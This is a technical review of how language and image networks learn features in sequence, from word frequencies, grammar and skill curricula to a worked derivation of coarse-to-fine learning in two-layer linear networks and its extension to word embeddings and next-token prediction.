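A model still encodes word frequencies after it stops predicting like a unigram model. Wang and colleagues trained linear probes to read a token's unigram log-probability from the model's activations, and the probes kept working after the model's predictions had diverged from unigram predictions. In *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), Chang and Bergen found something similar in the weights. They used a method that learns which parameters to switch off to find a subset that produces bigram predictions on its own. They describe these parameters as necessary and sufficient for bigram prediction, and as important to the model's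 performance. Such a subnetwork could have formed at any point in training, so its presence is little evidence about the order of learning, but it does suggest that a trained model still relies on simple statistics and adds to them.

### Dating grammar

Subject-verb agreement is a convenient test of grammar because two sentences can differ only in the verb ("The keys are" against "The keys is"). The model passes if it gives the correct verb the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) found that the billion-parameter Pythia model scored near 50% after 128 million training tokens and above 90% after 4 billion. Judging from their curves, the model may have learned agreement with irregular plurals such as "women" by about 1 billion tokens, before it learned agreement across a distracting clause.

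Wang and colleagues studied the same ability inside the 410-million-parameter model by training probes to predict, from the words before the verb, whether the verb should be singular or plural. The probes improved fastest at about step 300, while the model's accuracy at choosing correct sentences over incorrect ones improved fastest at about step 1,400. The information seems to have been present well before the model used it to choose a verb.

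Part of this gap may be due to a cue in the last word before the verb. A baseline that used only that word was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for always giving the more common answer. The probe beat this baseline only after about 1,000 steps, when it reached 93%. Wang and colleagues subtracted a control probe's score to remove what a probe can memorise about individual words, but a probe's first success does not necessarily mean that the model can find the subject of a sentence.

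Shirin Abkenar and colleagues tested word forms more broadly, in six Pythia models at 27 checkpoints each and in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. They gave a model an opening such as "I love" and compared the probabilities of a correct continuation ("books.") and an incorrect one ("book."). The full stop makes "book." incorrect, since "I love book" could otherwise continue as "I love book clubs". By the end of training, both families gave the correct form roughly 30 to 35 times the probability of the incorrect one.

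They measured the learning of meaning differently, by calculating the cosine similarity between a word's vector at each checkpoint and its vector at the end of training. In Pythia, this similarity began to rise well after 1 billion tokens and levelled off after 100 billion. They concluded that models learn the forms of words (morphology) before their meanings (semantics).

| Change in Pythia models | Approximate step | Tokens seen | Source |
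|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of correct word forms starts to rise | by 50 | by 0.1 billion | Shirin Abkenar and colleagues |
| Predictions closest to word frequencies | 128 to 256 | 0.3 to 0.5 billion | Wang and colleagues |
| Probes for the verb's number improve fastest | 300 | 0.6 billion | Wang and colleagues |
| Agreement accuracy improves fastest | 1,400 | 3 billion | Wang and colleagues |
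| Preference for correct word forms levels off | 500 to 5,000 | 1 to 10 billion | Shirin Abkenar and colleagues |
| Word vectors settle near their final state | after 48,000 | after 100 billion | Shirin Abkenar and colleagues |

The onset in the first row is suspiciously early, because at 0.1 billion tokens the models were still moving towards plain word frequencies. In the individual examples, Shirin Abkenar and colleagues mark the onset where the curve for the correct form first turns, but a model that was learning only how common "books" is could produce the same turn. The gap between correct and incorrect forms is better evidence of morphology, as long as the correct forms are not also more common.

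The last row has a different problem, because a word's vector can carry meaning while it is still moving. The measure also depends on the length of the run. OLMo 3's vectors levelled off at about 2 trillion of its 5.9 trillion tokens and Pythia's at 100 billion of 300 billion, both about a third of the way through. If meaning took a fixed amount of text to learn, OLMo 3's vectors should have levelled off far sooner.

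Biderman and colleagues cite earlier work by Saphra and Lopez (2019), in which representations of syntax also emerged before those of semantics. But the conclusion depends on what researchers count as semantics. Wang and colleagues included a probe for noun supersenses, which are broad classes of meaning such as person, animal or artifact. Their measure of learning, explained below, had its main peak between steps 64 and 1,000 for most of the grammatical and semantic classes. Models may therefore learn the broad meanings of nouns at about the same time as grammar, and finer details of meaning much later.

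### From single tokens to grammatical classes

Bayazit and colleagues used sparse crosscoders to track how a model arrives at its answers on agreement, which can't be determined from its score alone. A crosscoder breaks a model's internal activity into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active on any one token. Several checkpoints share one dictionary, so researchers can follow the same feature from one checkpoint to another.

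They applied the method to Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM, each with about a billion parameters. For each model, they chose four checkpoints at which accuracy or internal activity had changed markedly. The dictionaries had 16,384 features and covered the middle layer.

For every feature, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would change if the feature were set to zero. Let $E_i^c$ be this effect for feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$. The share of the effect that belongs to each checkpoint is then

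$$R_i^c = \frac{|E_i^c|}{\sum_{c'} |E_i^{c'}|}$$

In Pythia, the shares compare how much a feature mattered at three checkpoints, after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, and they add up to one apart from rounding. A feature that responded to the word piece "-ans", as in "vans", mattered most at the first checkpoint, with shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15. A feature for plural nouns that denote people, such as "students", mattered most at the second, with shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30. A feature for prepositions mattered almost entirely at the last, with shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99.

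Among the most important features, early ones tended to respond to particular tokens and later ones to whole grammatical classes. New features kept appearing after 4 billion tokens, although accuracy had already levelled off. BLOOM showed a similar trend across languages. At 6 billion tokens, it had a main-verb feature only for English, and the features common to several languages mostly detected punctuation. By 341 billion tokens, the most important features for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese overlapped much more, although the overlap had dipped at 55 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared far less with the other languages.

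This progression from narrow to broad is the opposite of hypernym bias, but it is compatible with the order in which models learn n-grams. In photographs, simple statistics can separate broad groups, because the average picture of a ship differs from the average picture of a dog. In text, the simplest statistics are those of single tokens. A model can respond to "-ans" by looking at one token, whereas a feature for plural nouns that denote people has to respond to hundreds of tokens that look nothing alike. A language model that learns simple features first may therefore learn narrow ones before broad ones.

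The evidence for this progression is weaker than that for the order of n-grams. Bayazit and colleagues labeled the top ten features at each checkpoint by hand, using the text that activated them most, and they acknowledge that such labels are partly subjective. Early features were also harder to interpret, so a broad but untidy one might have gone unlabeled. Crosscoders build on a simpler method, sparse autoencoders, and Biderman and colleagues warn that retraining a sparse autoencoder from a different random start can produce different features.

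### Concepts that keep engaging the loss

A probe can detect a concept in a model's activity, but not whether training is still affecting that concept. Wang and colleagues devised a measure of this effect, Concept Energy, and applied it to 12 concepts in two Pythia models at 19 checkpoints. Five concepts were n-gram statistics, four were grammatical and three concerned meaning.

The method starts with a probe, whose weights pick out the directions in the model's activity that encode the concept. The next step is to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the activity, which gives the directions in which a small change would affect the loss most. Let $\pi$ be the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies along the concept's directions. A random set of $k$ directions out of $d$ would capture $k/d$ on average, so Wang and colleagues define the engagement of the concept as

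$$E = \log_2 \frac{\pi}{k/d}$$

They then subtract the engagement of a control probe, trained on the same inputs with random labels for each word. Suppose both probes use 1% of the directions. If the concept's directions capture 8% of the gradient and the control's capture 2%, their engagements are 3 and 1. The Concept Energy is the difference, 2, which means the loss is four times as sensitive along the concept's directions as along the control's.

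Concept Energy was near zero for most concepts during the first 32 steps. From step 64 onwards, it was positive in about nine out of ten measurements. It first peaked before the probe's steepest improvement for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 of 12 in the larger one. Wang and colleagues say this supports the idea that pressure from the loss builds up before a concept becomes easy to read.

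The result depends on how the energy is timed, and using its first peak favours the idea most. With the highest peak instead, the energy came first for 8 of 12 concepts in one model and 7 in the other. With the step at which half the total energy had accumulated, it came first for only 4 of 12 in each model.

About 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak. The energy for unigram log-probability peaked early, fell, and rose again late in training, long after the predictions had stopped resembling word frequencies. The energy for grammatical classes and noun supersenses mostly had one main peak, then declined but stayed positive. The simplest statistics came first, but training did not proceed in stages that each finished before the next began.

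The probes also complicate the crosscoder results. Parts of speech, including prepositions, seem to become readable in Pythia within the first 1,000 steps or so, but the feature for prepositions became important for agreement only after 4 billion tokens, at about step 2,000 or later. A model can represent a broad class long before it relies on that class for a particular task. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap across seven models at eight checkpoints. With the same penalty on size, preserving a model's predictions took 6.6% of the candidate components of its activity, while preserving what a separate readout could decode took 83.4%. Wang and colleagues also caution that Concept Energy does not prove that a model uses a concept.

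### The order of skills

Liu and colleagues asked whether different models learn whole skills in the same order. They propose that pretraining follows an "implicit curriculum", in which models learn simple skills before the skills composed of them. Of their 91 tasks, 53 were simple, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming the capital of Afghanistan. The other 38 chained simple tasks, for example turning "run" into "RUNNING".

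The study tested models from Pythia, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and LLM360, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about 20 checkpoints each. A skill counted as acquired at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold, usually 80%. The models first learned to copy and, in simple cases, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. They then learned to change letter case, followed by word forms and then translation. They learned multi-step arithmetic and many of the chained tasks last or not at all.

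The order was similar across models. Liu and colleagues compared all 45 pairs of ten models using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. The correlation was high even between Amber and Crystal, which trained on very different mixtures of text and code. This agreement helps address Biderman and colleagues' concern that findings about training can depend on the random seed. Liu and colleagues also cite van der Wal and colleagues, who repeated Pythia's training in 50 further runs and found consistent phases across seeds and sizes.

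The agreement weakens when the threshold is relative. Liu and colleagues also dated each skill by when a model reached 50% or 80% of its own best accuracy on the task. The mean correlation fell to 0.53 and 0.50 respectively, and for the least similar pair of models it fell below 0.1. This matters for any comparison with image networks, because Malashin and colleagues also used a relative measure, defining hypernym bias by when a network gets close to its own final accuracy.

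Liu and colleagues argue that the fixed threshold is better, since a weak model can reach 80% of its best score without any real skill if that score is very poor. That is true, but the fixed threshold favours tasks on which a model ends up doing well, so it partly measures how easy a task is rather than how early the model learns it. They also gave the same final date to every skill that a model never acquired, so tasks that all the models fail, such as many that involve spelling a word backwards, add to the agreement without providing any evidence about the order of learning. Restricting the comparison to tasks that every model eventually masters would remove most of both problems.

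The evidence that parts come before wholes is also weaker than it looks. In 54 of the 76 cases that Liu and colleagues counted, the chained task arrived no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases it arrived before one part, and in 3 it arrived before both. Simple arithmetic would produce much of this pattern. If a task needs two steps that each succeed with probability $a$, and the errors are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability $a^2$. It passes 80% only when

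$$a > \sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$$

By then each part has already passed the threshold, even if the model learned all three tasks at the same rate. Ties also count in favour of the hypothesis, and they are likely with so few checkpoints. Liu and colleagues put the spacing at roughly 20 billion tokens. Pythia had already learned agreement and basic word forms by that point, so their study can't show the order in which the earliest skills were learned.

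All three strong exceptions involved giving the first letter of a word. This may be because the first letter of a translation is easier to produce than the whole translation, so the chained task is in a sense simpler.

More surprisingly, Liu and colleagues could predict a model's learning curve on a chained task from its internal activity and its curves on other tasks. For each task, they averaged the model's activity over prompts it answered correctly, which gave one vector per task. They then hid the curve of one chained task and predicted it from the other tasks' curves, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors. The predictions accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation in the hidden curves, depending on the model. When they predicted from simple tasks alone, the average error in accuracy rose from about 0.11 to 0.24, although the shape of the curves remained fairly predictable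 in most models. Tasks that a model handles in similar ways seem to develop together, but this does not require one to be built from the other.

Models could extract a fact from a given passage and produce correct word forms before they could recall a country's capital from memory. The rule that turns "run" into "running" applies to thousands of verbs, and every page of text contains examples, whereas a capital belongs to one country and comes up rarely. This order fits the sense of "simple" as "shared by many examples", but frequency in the training text would predict the same order.

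### Do language models learn hypernyms before hyponyms?

None of the studies above tests whether a language model learns that a beagle is an animal before it learns that a beagle is a dog. The probe for noun supersenses comes closest, but it shows only when a model learns broad classes, not narrower ones. In the tasks on capitals and currencies, Liu and colleagues accepted only the exact answer, so a model that answered "euro" for the currency of the United States scored the same as one that answered "banana". Counting how many wrong answers were currencies would show whether the model learned the category before the fact. Malashin and colleagues did a similar analysis for images.

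Trained language models contain hierarchies of categories. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, examined four models from the Llama and Qwen families, using trees of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For each level of a tree, they fitted a linear map between the model's representation of an item and that of its parent, such as "Osaka" and "Japan". They then tested the maps on branches not used in the fitting. In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps identified the right parent for 52% of research topics and 93% of organisations, with the other trees in between. Adding and subtracting the resulting vectors could also change the model's answers, so the hierarchy affects what the model predicts.

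Their examples include errors at both the narrow and the broad level. Llama's representation of Leping, a Chinese city, pointed to India as its country but correctly to Eastern Asia as its region. The representation of "dolphin" pointed correctly to the cetaceans, the group of whales and dolphins, but to fish instead of mammals. Unlike an image classifier scored on a class tree, a language model can be right about the narrow category and wrong about the broad one, so a test on text could detect whether a model learns fine categories before coarse ones.

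A proper test would measure a model's knowledge of the same items at several levels of a category tree, at many checkpoints. Early checkpoints matter most, since the supersense results suggest that broad classes may form within the first 2 billion tokens. The test would also have to account for guessing, either with random groups, as on ImageNet, or by offering two options at every level.

Word frequency is the harder problem. Models learn early which words are common, so a checkpoint might complete "A beagle is a kind of" with "animal" just because "animal" is a common word. We can remove this head start by subtracting the score that the word gets without the beagle:

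$$S = \ln P(\text{animal} \mid \text{A beagle is a kind of}) - \ln P(\text{animal} \mid \text{This is a kind of})$$

The two words in a pair may also often occur together, and the subtraction doesn't correct for this. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that, in word puzzles, Pythia and OLMo 3 tended to favour words that often appear near the clues over the correct answer. A careful test would therefore count how often "beagle" appears near "animal" and near "dog" in the training text, and compare only pairs with similar counts.

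The most informative test items would be those for which breadth and frequency predict different learning orders. For example, "carnivore" is a broader category than "cat" but a much rarer word. A model should learn that a tabby is a carnivore before it learns that a tabby is a cat if breadth determines the order, and afterward if frequency does.

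## Why the broadest distinctions come first in linear networks

Large image and language models are too complicated for anyone to calculate in advance what they will learn first. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli studied a network that can compute only weighted sums and derived a formula for how far it has learned each distinction at any moment in training. The formula shows why broad distinctions usually come first and when they don't.

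### A network that computes only weighted sums

The network's task is to learn the properties of things. Its input identifies an item, such as a canary, and its output should list what is true of that item. Suppose there are four items and seven properties, with a 1 wherever the item has the property:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
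| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The word "animal" doesn't appear in the table. The only sign of the category is that the canary and the salmon share two properties, while the canary and the oak share one.

Each item has an input unit of its own, so the input vector $x$ contains a single 1 and is otherwise zero. A matrix of weights $W_1$ turns this input into the activity of a hidden layer, and a matrix $W_2$ turns that activity into the predicted properties $\hat y$:

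$$\hat y = W_2 W_1 x$$

The network has no ReLU units or other nonlinear steps between its two weight matrices, so it is linear. The product of the matrices is also a matrix, so a network with one layer of weights could compute every function that this one can. But as *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) notes in a review of such networks, adding a hidden layer dramatically changes the course of learning. Linear networks are therefore good for studying depth, because any difference between one layer and two must come from how they learn.

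Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and actual properties. If the steps are small, the weights hardly change within an epoch, and only averages over the examples matter. The important average is $\Sigma^{yx}$, the correlation between each property and each input. In this example, it is the table above, apart from a scale factor. The weights then change according to

$$\tau\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^{\top}\left(\Sigma^{yx} - W_2W_1\right), \qquad \tau\frac{dW_2}{dt} = \left(\Sigma^{yx} - W_2W_1\right)W_1^{\top}$$

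where $t$ counts epochs and $\tau$ is a constant that is larger when the steps are smaller. The expression in brackets is the network's remaining error. Each layer changes in proportion to this error multiplied by the weights of the other layer. If both layers start near zero, both therefore learn slowly at first, however large the error is.

### Four modes in the table

The next step is to split the table into modes by singular value decomposition:

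$$\Sigma^{yx} = \sum_{\alpha} s_\alpha\, u_\alpha v_\alpha^{\top}$$

For each mode $\alpha$, the vector $v_\alpha$ gives every item a position on some dimension, $u_\alpha$ does the same for every property, and the singular value $s_\alpha$ is the strength of the mode. The example has four modes:

| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all items share | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.65 |
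| Animal against plant | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.73 |
| Canary against salmon | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Oak against rose | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |

We can check the singular values by counting shared properties. The canary has three properties, of which it shares two with the salmon and one with each plant. The square of the singular value for a distinction is the canary's total overlap with its own side, including itself, minus its total overlap with the other side. For animal against plant, this is (3 + 2) − (1 + 1) = 3, so the singular value is √3, or about 1.73. For canary against salmon, the square is 3 − 2 = 1. The mode that all items share has no other side to subtract, so the square of its singular value is 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7.

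Saxe and colleagues used the same table in their simulations but multiplied it by a constant. This strengthens all the modes and speeds up learning without changing the order in which the network learns them.

### How a mode grows

The modes are useful because the network can learn each one independently of the others. Let $c$ be the strength with which the first layer passes on a mode, and $d$ the strength with which the second layer does. For each mode, the matrix equations reduce to

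$$\tau\frac{dc}{dt} = d\,(s - cd), \qquad \tau\frac{dd}{dt} = c\,(s - cd)$$

If the weights start small, $c$ and $d$ are nearly equal. The strength of the mode in the whole network is their product, $a = cd$, and the product rule gives

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a)$$

The factor $a$ makes growth feed on itself, because a stronger mode grows faster. The factor $(s-a)$ brings growth to a halt when the mode reaches its full strength. Starting from a strength $a_0$, the mode follows an S-shaped curve:

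$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

Early in training, the growth is exponential, and its rate is proportional to $s$. Small differences between singular values therefore compound into large differences between modes. The time a mode needs to grow from a small strength $\varepsilon$ to within $\varepsilon$ of its full strength is approximately

$$t = \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

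The logarithm changes little from one mode to another, so a mode with twice the singular value takes roughly half as long.

The formula also explains why learning can look like a series of stages. A mode with $s = 1$ that starts at 0.001 takes about 2.4τ to reach a tenth of its full strength and another 2.2τ to reach nine tenths. If it starts at one millionth instead, it takes about 5.8τ to reach a tenth, but still only 2.2τ more to reach nine tenths. With very small starting weights, the loss therefore stays on plateaus most of the time and falls quickly between them.

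### What the second layer of weights adds

In a network with one layer of weights, there is no other layer to multiply the error. The strength $b$ of a mode follows a simpler equation:

$$\tau\frac{db}{dt} = s - b$$

It rises quickly at first and then levels off, and it comes within $\varepsilon$ of its full strength after about

$$t = \tau\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

The singular value now appears only inside the logarithm. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the two formulas give these times for the example:

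| Mode | Singular value | Two layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all items share | 2.65 | 3.0τ | 7.9τ |
| Animal against plant | 1.73 | 4.3τ | 7.5τ |
| Within each pair | 1 | 6.9τ | 6.9τ |

With one layer, the broad distinction even finishes after the narrow ones, but only because a stronger mode has further to rise and the margin of 0.001 is the same for every mode. As a fraction of final strength, all modes are equally far along at every moment (63% after one τ, for instance). By this relative standard, which is also used for hypernym bias, the one-layer network learns its modes in no coarse-to-fine order, although it learns from the same data and ends with the same function.

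In this theory, the order therefore requires both data in which some modes are stronger than others and a hidden layer that makes the network learn the stronger modes earlier.

### Why hierarchical data make broad distinctions strong

In a table of four items, the pattern could result from how someone chose the properties. Saxe and colleagues therefore analysed data from a random process that imitates evolution. Each property starts at the top of a family tree with a value of +1 or −1 and passes down to the items at the tips, with a small chance of flipping on each branch. Two items that separated recently have had few chances to differ, so they share most of their properties.

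They proved that the modes of such data follow the branches of the tree and that broader distinctions have larger singular values. When every branch splits many times, the singular value for distinctions at level $l$ is approximately

$$s_l = \sqrt{\frac{N P\,\Delta_l}{M_l}}$$

where $N$ is the number of properties, $P$ the number of items and $M_l$ the number of branches at that level. $\Delta_l$ is the extra similarity between two items whose last common ancestor is at level $l$ rather than one level higher. If each branch splits into four and $\Delta_l$ stays about the same, the singular value halves with every level, and each level takes roughly twice as long to learn as the one above it.

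Broad distinctions come first because they involve more items. The distinction between canary and salmon is irrelevant to the properties of plants, so only two of the table's four columns contribute to that mode, while all four contribute to the mode that separates animals from plants.

A related result shows that the number of items and the number of properties they share can make up for each other. Saxe and colleagues hid a category of $K_o$ items and $K_f$ properties in a large random table with $N_o$ items and $N_f$ properties. An item in the category had each of the category's properties with a high probability $p$, and every other entry in the table was a 1 with a lower probability $q$. In the limit of large tables, the network could detect the category only if its coherence,

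$$C = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}}$$

was greater than 1. In a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, with the first factor equal to 1, a category of 40 items that share 40 properties passes this test. One of 30 items that share 40 properties fails it, and the network doesn't learn it at all.

The ImageNet experiments left open whether breadth or resemblance makes a category easy to learn. This formula helps answer that question, because the two count equally in it. For example, 80 items that share 20 properties are as coherent as 20 items that share 80 properties.

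The same mathematics applies to data without a tree structure. If the items form a ring, so that each resembles its neighbours, the modes are waves around the ring, and the lowest-frequency waves have the largest singular values. A two-layer linear network will then learn low frequencies before high ones. In this simple setting, the coarse-to-fine order of categories and spectral bias both occur because the network learns strong modes first.

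### Why salmon seem to fly for a while

A network that learns modes one at a time can become temporarily more wrong about a particular fact. In the example, salmon don't fly, so the correct output for "flies" is 0. The network's prediction is the sum of what each mode contributes, and at full strength the contributions are:

- +0.25 from what all items share, because one item in four flies;
- +0.25 from animal against plant, because one animal in two flies;
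- −0.5 from canary against salmon;
- 0 from oak against rose.

After the network has learned the first two modes, it predicts a 50% chance of flying for any animal. Its prediction for the salmon therefore rises towards 0.5, then returns to 0 as the network learns to tell the salmon from the canary. If every mode starts at a strength of 0.001, the formula gives a peak of about 0.38 after 2.6τ. The peak is below 0.5 because the third mode is already growing by then. If the modes start at one millionth, the network learns them further apart in time and the peak is about 0.48.

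The total error over all items and properties falls throughout, because during the rise other entries improve by more than the salmon entry worsens. The effect depends on the hidden layer. With one layer of weights, all the modes grow in step, so the three contributions cancel at every moment and the network never predicts that the salmon can fly. More generally, Saxe and colleagues proved that every prediction of a one-layer network moves steadily in one direction.

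They compare these errors with false beliefs in children, such as the belief that worms have bones, which Susan Carey described. No child has seen a worm's bones, so direct experience of worms can't easily explain the belief. The belief makes sense if the child knows that many animals have bones and hasn't yet learned to distinguish worms from those animals. This explanation fits, but others would too. A stricter test would be to question the same children repeatedly and see whether such beliefs appear and vanish in the order the theory predicts.

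### Infants, and what they generalise

The theory builds most directly on *Semantic Cognition* (2004), in which Rogers and McClelland described a nonlinear network that learned the properties of animals and plants. The network's hidden representations first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. Saxe and colleagues reproduced this sequence from their formulas, without running a simulation.

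Psychologists, including Mandler and McDonough in their studies of infants, have found a similar order in people. According to their work, children grasp broad conceptual distinctions before finer ones, starting before they can speak. Only the order of learning can be compared between network and child. The theory measures time in units of τ, which have no known equivalent in months, and nobody has measured the table of properties that an infant experiences.

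A second point of comparison is how children extend a new fact. If they hear that canaries are warm-blooded, younger children are inclined to extend this even to distantly related items, and older ones only to close relatives. To model this, Saxe and colleagues gave the network a new property of one item $i$ and adjusted only the weights from the hidden layer to that property. The network then predicts the property for another item $j$ with strength

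$$\hat y_j = \frac{h_j^{\top} h_i}{\lVert h_i\rVert^2}$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the hidden representations of the two items. Items with similar representations receive the property, and the representations grow apart during training. For a new fact about the canary, the numbers in our example are:

| Modes learned so far | Prediction for salmon | Prediction for oak |
|---|---|---|
| What all items share | 1.00 | 1.00 |
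| Also animal against plant | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| All four | 0.37 | 0.14 |

At first, the network extends the fact to everything. Later, it extends the fact fully to the other animal but only weakly to the oak. By the end, it extends the fact only weakly to both. How a network generalises therefore depends on when training stops, even if it has learned the same facts about canaries.

### When the middle level comes first

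Other evidence about people seems to point the other way. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) showed that people learn and prefer to use names for a middle level of categories, which they called the basic level. For example, people learn "bird" sooner than "animal" or "robin", and prefer to use it.

This need not contradict the evidence on infants. Saxe and colleagues point out that naming experiments involve older children and adults, whereas the broad distinctions appear before children can speak. "Bird" may also be a more frequent word. But they acknowledge that neither explanation is complete, because people often learn the basic level first even in experiments with invented categories whose frequencies the researchers control.

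They therefore looked for data in which a middle level would come first in their own network. Counting similarities shows what such data must look like. Suppose we record each property as above or below average, rather than as present or absent, so that the similarity between two items can be negative. Let the canary and the salmon stand for birds and fish. Each animal has a similarity of 3 to itself, −1 to the other animal and 0 to the two plants. The same pattern holds for the oak and the rose.

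The squared singular value is then 3 − 1 − 0 − 0 = 2 for animal against plant and 3 − (−1) = 4 for bird against fish, so the singular values are 1.41 and 2. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the network separates birds from fish after about 3.8τ and animals from plants only after about 5.1τ.

In the regular trees that the formula covers, the middle level overtakes the broad one only if birds resemble fish less than they resemble plants. Someone sorting these items by similarity alone would then not group birds with fish, so the category "animal" would have to rest on something else, perhaps a few properties that people consider especially important. Saxe and colleagues show that this structure would produce a basic-level advantage, but they don't show that real birds, fish and trees have this structure.

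A small change in the data can also change the categories themselves. When Saxe and colleagues added one property to their table that only the canary and the rose had, such as bright colours, the broadest modes stayed much the same. But the narrowest modes, which had separated canary from salmon and oak from rose, now grouped the canary with the rose and the salmon with the oak, even though the salmon's own properties hadn't changed.

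### What the derivation assumes

The formulas require small steps, small starting weights that are about equally strong in both layers, and a squared-error loss. Saxe and colleagues confirmed in simulations that small random starting weights are close enough to these conditions. The formulas don't cover networks that have already learned a lot when training begins, so they don't predict how a pretrained model such as BERT will learn during fine-tuning.

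The assumption that matters most for image classifiers is that the inputs are uncorrelated. In the example, the input for "canary" is no more similar to the input for "salmon" than to the one for "oak", so the items resemble each other only in their outputs. An ImageNet classifier is the reverse, since its thousand output labels are unrelated and the classes resemble each other only in the pictures.

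If the inputs were unrelated to one another, the labels were too, and all classes were equally common, every distinction between classes would have the same singular value, and the theory would predict no order of learning. The theory can explain hypernym bias in image classifiers only if similarity between pictures has the same effect as shared properties, which is plausible. With one label per picture, the input-output correlations amount to an average picture of each class, and if the average pictures of animals resemble one another, the distinction between animals and artifacts will again be a strong mode. But correlations among the pixels also mean that the modes generally no longer grow independently, so the formula for the learning time doesn't apply without changes.

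Real classifiers are nonlinear as well, which raises the separate question of whether they too learn simple functions first.

### Word vectors

The assumption about inputs is easier to satisfy in text, because the symbol "canary" is no more like "salmon" than like "oak". Several theories from 2025 therefore apply the analysis to language, replacing the table of properties with a table of which words occur together.

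Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, studied word2vec, a method from 2013 that learns a vector for every word. Training pulls the vectors of two words together if the words often appear near each other and pushes unrelated words apart. The exact loss is hard to analyse, so they replaced it with an approximation that is accurate when the vectors are short. With a suitable weighting of word pairs, training then amounts to fitting a table with the entries

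$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\left(P_{ij} + P_iP_j\right)}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ occur together and $P_iP_j$ is how often they would do so by chance. An entry is positive if the two words attract each other and negative if they avoid each other.

The network learns the modes of this table one at a time. A mode of strength $\lambda$ grows along an S-shaped curve in a time of about $(1/\lambda)\ln(\lambda/\sigma_0^2)$, where $\sigma_0$ is its singular value in the starting weights. This has the same form as the learning time for the canary and the oak. The result requires tiny starting weights but, unlike earlier results of this kind, no special assumptions about the data. For random starting weights, Karkada and colleagues give a derivation that they expect can be made rigorous.

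In a test on 2 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the modes grew at close to the times the theory predicted, even with ordinary starting weights and small random batches. The approximate model solved 65.1% of the problems in a standard test of analogies ("man is to woman as king is to what?"), close to the 68.0% that word2vec solved.

The first three modes corresponded to biography, government and geography. The words closest to the first were names such as "David" and "Jones", and those closest to the third included "bay" and "road". By the hundredth mode, the closest words no longer had a recognisable theme. This is a coarse-to-fine order of topics. "Jones" and "David" belong together because both appear in articles about people, and biography probably comes first because Wikipedia has so many such articles. The result doesn't show that the vectors separate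 animals from plants before they separate birds from fish.

More specific relations can also depend on early modes. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* that earlier studies had observed analogies between words even when the vectors contained only the strongest modes of a co-occurrence table. The analogies improved as more modes were added, then leveled off. Karkada and colleagues traced the difference between "went" and "going" to a few dominant modes, many of them related to history or change over time. In their theory, adding modes is equivalent to training for longer. They found that the modes learned early carry most of the signal for such a relation, while later ones add mostly noise.

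### Predicting the next word

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, brought the theory closer to modern language models. Their table has a row for each word and a column for each context, which is the sequence of words that comes before. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training text, however often, and 0 otherwise. They then subtract each column's average from its entries. "The organism that grows roots is" and "The organism that has green leaves is" have similar columns because mostly the same words can follow them.

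Zhao and Thrampoulidis assumed that the network can give each context whatever representation suits it best, regardless of the words it contains. With squared error, the problem then becomes the one that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved, and the time to learn a mode is again inversely proportional to its singular value. Language models train with cross-entropy, for which the modes do not grow independently. In experiments with cross-entropy, Zhao and Thrampoulidis saw the modes learned in the same order, but they left the proof to future work.

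One of these experiments trained a small two-layer transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". After 20 epochs, its predictions distinguished the contexts that apply to all animals from those that apply to all plants. Narrower contexts such as "lives in water" and "reproduces with pollen" became distinct between epochs 40 and 200. This result supports the theory in a nonlinear network with attention, although the sentences were designed to contain a clear hierarchy.

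Single modes were hard to interpret in less artificial text. Zhao and Thrampoulidis built tables of 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts from children's stories and from Wikipedia. They had to combine the five to seven strongest modes to get recognisable groups, such as past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers. Most of these groups were grammatical, which Zhao and Thrampoulidis attribute to the small samples and simple contexts. The strongest modes of a text may therefore not match any category a person would name, broad or narrow.

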